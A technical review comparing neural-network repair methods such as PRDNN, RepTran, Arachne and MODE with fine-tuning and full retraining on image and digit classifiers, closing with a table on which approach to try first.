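
Fine-tuning had a hard task because its training data contained almost no failures to learn from. PRDNN put constraints on more than 150,000 corners, and fine-tuning got an equally large number of random points from the same slices of the input space, but only three of those points originally violated the rule. Random sampling is a poor way to collect training examples when violations are this rare. Searching for violations, as counterexample-guided methods do, would have given fine-tuning a fairer test.

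Cautious fine-tuning worked surprisingly well when it trained either of the last two layers. It corrected all 5,466 unseen violations, broke fewer than 1% of the correct answers, and finished within three seconds. But it left between 10 and 50 errors among the sampled points, so it did not satisfy the rule. That makes it unsuitable for a safety rule that must hold without exception, though it would have been a reasonable choice for a rule that only has to hold nearly everywhere.

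### Fine-tuning a vision transformer

In the most recent comparison, in 2026, Ishimoto and colleagues tested their search method, RepTran, against the three versions of PRoViT on the same 18 types of error in classifying photographs. One version only fine-tunes, one only solves a linear program, and one fine-tunes for a single round and then solves a linear program to fix the remaining errors. PRoViT normally edits the layer that computes the class scores, but here all three versions edited the feed-forward part of the last block, as RepTran does.

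Ishimoto and colleagues report each version's difference from RepTran in relative terms, so a rise in repair rate from 50% to 55% counts as a 10% increase. The table adds approximate rates, calculated by applying their figures for each error type to RepTran's results.

| Method | Repair rate | Change | Break rate | Change | Change in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepTran | 74.7% | – | 1.5% | – | – |
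| Fine-tuning | about 81% | +10% | about 1.8% | +20% | −84% |
| Fine-tuning, then linear program | about 77% | +5% | about 1.1% | −20% | +51% |

On Tiny-ImageNet, the linear program alone exceeded the 30-minute limit for five of the nine error types. In the other 13 cases, its repair rate was 1% higher than RepTran's, its break rate was 22% higher, and it took 90% longer. The timeouts are probably weak evidence about PRoViT's usual last-layer repair, which Nawas and colleagues ran on as many as 10,000 images.

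Ishimoto and colleagues correctly conclude that, on average, no version of PRoViT beats RepTran on repair rate, break rate and time together. The version that fine-tunes and then solves a linear program fixed more of the targeted errors than RepTran and broke roughly 40 fewer correct answers per repair, but it took about 13 minutes on average instead of 8. The three measures are not equally important, since an engineer repairing a classifier once would gladly wait five more minutes for a better repair.

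The linear program wasn't always necessary. For the most common and third most common confusions in Tiny-ImageNet, the combined version took almost no time and had the same repair and break rates as fine-tuning alone, probably because the single round of fine-tuning had already corrected the whole repair set.

### Did fine-tuning overfit?

Ishimoto and colleagues say that fine-tuning was fast because it overfit, since it trained until the network classified a few dozen failing images correctly. Overfitting normally means learning the training examples in a way that doesn't carry over to new ones. If fine-tuning had overfit in this sense, its repair rate on the test set should have been low.

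It had a higher repair rate than RepTran for 15 of the 18 error types, the same rate for one, and a lower rate for two. The published figures also imply that it corrected every targeted test error for eight of the types. Those test sets had only 8 to 28 errors each, but the results are hard to reconcile with overfitting.

The argument that fine-tuning overfits therefore depends on the break rate, where the average is misleading. Fine-tuning broke 20% more correct answers than RepTran on average, but two of the 18 types, with increases of 145% and 218%, account for almost all of that difference. It broke fewer correct answers than RepTran for ten of the types, and the median difference was about 4% in its favour.

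The worst case, false positives for one class in Tiny-ImageNet, also explains the time figure. Fine-tuning took 172% longer than RepTran there, which works out to almost exactly 30 minutes in total. That matches the time limit set for the linear program, so the network probably never classified the whole repair set correctly, and fine-tuning probably kept changing it until something stopped the run. In the other 17 cases, fine-tuning needed at most 3% of RepTran's time, or roughly ten seconds.

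Ishimoto and colleagues' comparison of RepTran with fine-tuning is open to criticism because fine-tuning had no sensible rule for when to stop. An engineer could limit the number of rounds, or stop when accuracy falls on a validation set. The paper's description suggests that fine-tuning used only misclassified images, whereas RepTran's search also rewarded edits that preserved correct answers. Adding correctly classified images to the training examples should help fine-tuning.

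The criticism that fine-tuning overfits the repair set has some support only for false positives. Fine-tuning corrected only about half of the unseen false positives, even though in most cases it had learned all of those in the repair set. RepTran did slightly worse, at 48%, so the difficulty seems to come from the errors themselves rather than the choice of method.

### Focused edits and broad improvement

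In 2019, Sohn and colleagues compared Arachne with fine-tuning, giving each method five failing and 200 passing images. They counted a run as successful if it corrected at least one failing image and broke none of the passing ones.

By that standard, Arachne did much better than fine-tuning. For the second most common confusion between everyday objects, it succeeded in 80% of runs, compared with 20% for fine-tuning. But fine-tuning corrected 75% of the failing images in those runs, and Arachne only 44%. Fine-tuning usually didn't meet the standard because it made about 1% of the passing images (two out of 200) fail. On traffic signs, fine-tuning did worse than Arachne, and for one confusion it corrected 10% of the failing images, compared with 52% for Arachne.

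The results on 10,000 test images give a better idea of the overall effect. The table covers the most common confusion for each classifier, averaged over 30 runs.

| Classifier and method | Errors fixed | Correct answers broken | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects, Arachne | 106 | 98 | +8 |
| Everyday objects, fine-tuning | 549 | 452 | +97 |
| Clothing, Arachne | 67 | 89 | −22 |
| Clothing, fine-tuning | 141 | 122 | +19 |

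On pictures of everyday objects, the aim was to stop the network from classifying cats as dogs. Fine-tuning corrected the network's answers on 200 pictures of cats, and Arachne corrected 90. But fine-tuning also made about 356 correct answers wrong on classes other than cats and dogs, compared with about 41 for Arachne.

Fine-tuning is better on both datasets if only accuracy matters. But when people or other programs rely on the network's existing behaviour, Arachne's smaller drift may matter more than fine-tuning's 89 extra correct answers.

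Two features of the experiment favour fine-tuning. Sohn and colleagues deliberately under-trained the classifiers, so almost any further training was likely to help. They also used test accuracy to decide when to stop fine-tuning, which inflates its test results. However, they made little attempt to optimise fine-tuning, and they call their own baseline too simplistic.

The revised Arachne later corrected far more of the targeted errors than Apricot, which also uses further training. Sohn and colleagues point out that Apricot is designed to raise general accuracy, not to remove one particular confusion. The two comparisons are consistent. Further training tends to help a classifier as a whole, while a search aimed at one type of error changes less and can correct more errors of that type.

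### Training on selected examples

Some methods keep the training algorithm but choose more carefully what it trains on or which weights it may change. In *MODE*, Ma, Liu and colleagues assume that engineers can't easily fix a model's bugs by modifying the model directly. Their method finds the features behind an error by comparing the network's internal values on inputs it classifies correctly with those on inputs it misclassifies. It then selects unused training examples that emphasise those features and trains the network further.

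Usman and colleagues ran MODE on the two digit classifiers they had repaired with NNrepair. The changes in test accuracy are in percentage points.

| Digit classifier | Accuracy before | NNrepair | MODE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 96.34% | +0.20 | +0.37 |
| Stronger | 98.89% | +0.02 | −0.40 |

On 10,000 test digits, retraining with MODE classified 17 more correctly than NNrepair did on the weaker network, but 42 fewer on the stronger one. Usman and colleagues accept that retraining can achieve more when a network is initially poor. An already accurate network has less room to improve through further training and more accuracy to lose, and none of MODE's ten runs improved the stronger classifier.

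The comparison slightly favors NNrepair, because its figures are the best of several settings, chosen on the test set, while MODE's are averages over ten runs. The differences are also small enough to depend on which digits happen to be in the test set. NNrepair takes hours to generate constraints, which is a long time for 2 to 20 more correctly classified digits, particularly as a network of this kind usually trains from scratch in minutes.

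In *Repairing misclassifications in neural networks using limited data*, Henriksen, Leofante and Lomuscio (2022) present I-REPAIR, which applies gradient descent only to selected weights to correct a finite list of misclassified inputs, without access to the original training set. They report accuracy losses up to 90% smaller than those of other repair methods, but this best-case figure doesn't show the typical improvement. In a later test by Ma, Wang and colleagues on a backdoored classifier, I-REPAIR did worse than ProRepair on both images with the backdoor trigger and ordinary images.

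I-REPAIR is both a repair method and a restricted form of fine-tuning, and ProRepair also relies on gradient descent. Choosing between repair and fine-tuning often means deciding how many weights to train, what to train them on, and whether to check the result with a solver.

### What full retraining would involve

None of these experiments includes full retraining, which would mean training a new network on the original data plus the failing examples. The main arguments against it are training time and access to data. Sotoudeh and Thakur say that training SqueezeNet takes days or weeks, and that privacy rules may have required a company to delete the original data. *PRUNE* (2025) adds the case of an engineer who got the network from a third party and never had the data.

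These are good reasons, but they don't apply to many of the networks in repair experiments. Sotoudeh and Thakur's digit classifier has 88,010 parameters and trains in a few minutes at most, which is less time than PRDNN took to repair the classifier's second layer. Ishimoto and colleagues made their photograph classifiers by training a public model for two rounds, and held back a fifth of the labelled training images for repair. Training again with all the images would have been a natural baseline, and would probably have taken less than an hour on the same graphics card.

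Such a baseline might still have missed the targeted errors. The most common confusion in CIFAR-100 gave 19 failing images for repair. Added to 40,000 training images, they would make up less than 0.05% of the data. Even if the network had a high loss of 3 on each, correcting all 19 would lower the average loss by only about 0.0014. Repeating the failing images would give them more influence. Twenty copies of each would raise their share to about 1%, but too many copies could bring back the forgetting that makes fine-tuning risky.

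*An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* studies a classifier built from a company's images of cars. The paper's reasons for repairing such models are that retraining needs data and does not always fix the intended defects.

Retraining can also change many answers, because training involves random choices and two runs on the same data produce different networks. Sotoudeh and Thakur warn that retraining can change a network arbitrarily and, in many cases, introduce new errors. An engineer who retrains should therefore compare the old and new networks as carefully as they would after a repair.

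Retraining can teach a network something new. Sohn and colleagues say that Arachne only shifts a network's priorities, because it adds no information beyond the failing inputs. It therefore can't make up for a training set that lacks whole kinds of image. Shifting priorities can still be enough when some errors matter more than others. In their later study, for example, Arachne raised a gender classifier's accuracy on images of women from 86.8% to 88.8% without any new data.

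The side effects of repeated repairs also add up. Sohn and colleagues used Arachne to try to correct 20 errors, one after another, in a fully trained classifier of everyday objects. It succeeded 15 times, but accuracy on 5,000 other images fell from 72.3% to 70.0%, or about 115 more errors. The tenth patch raised accuracy by 0.28 points, because correcting one horse image also corrected more than 30 others, while the eighteenth lowered it by 0.64 points.

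### Choosing between them

Fine-tuning is usually the best first step, because it is quick, needs little data and has matched or beaten repair in several of these comparisons. An engineer should include passing inputs, try several learning rates and choose among the results on validation examples. If the chosen result is good enough, the engineer doesn't need a solver. The table applies only after the engineer has ruled out a fault in how inputs reach the network.

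| Circumstances | Option to try first | Reason or main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Errors are widespread, and the original data and enough computing time are available | Retraining | Can improve the whole network, but may miss a specific error and change many answers |
| Failures share a cause, and there are passing inputs and validation examples | Fine-tuning | Did best on foggy digits, but a bad learning rate can ruin the network |
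| Every listed example must be right, and they belong to only a few classes | One round of fine-tuning, then a linear program for the last layer | Guarantees the listed examples only |
| Listed failures have little in common but still need correcting | Linear program for a late layer, with ordinary inputs as constraints | PRDNN had less drawdown than fine-tuning on the hard photographs |
| The network must be right for every input in a region | ProRepair, or fine-tuning followed by verification | Training on samples proves nothing about the points between them |
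| Only failing inputs are available | ProRepair | Works without passing inputs, though some ordinary accuracy may be lost |
| The engineer needs to know whether a particular layer can be repaired at all | Exact solver | A failed training run doesn't show that a repair is impossible |
| Users depend on the network's existing answers | Search over a few weights, as in Arachne | Changes fewer answers but also fixes fewer errors |
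| One dangerous error can't wait for retraining | Fine-tuning or repair as a stopgap | May break several correct answers for each error it fixes |
| Several earlier repairs have lowered accuracy | Retraining | Further patches are likely to add to the loss |
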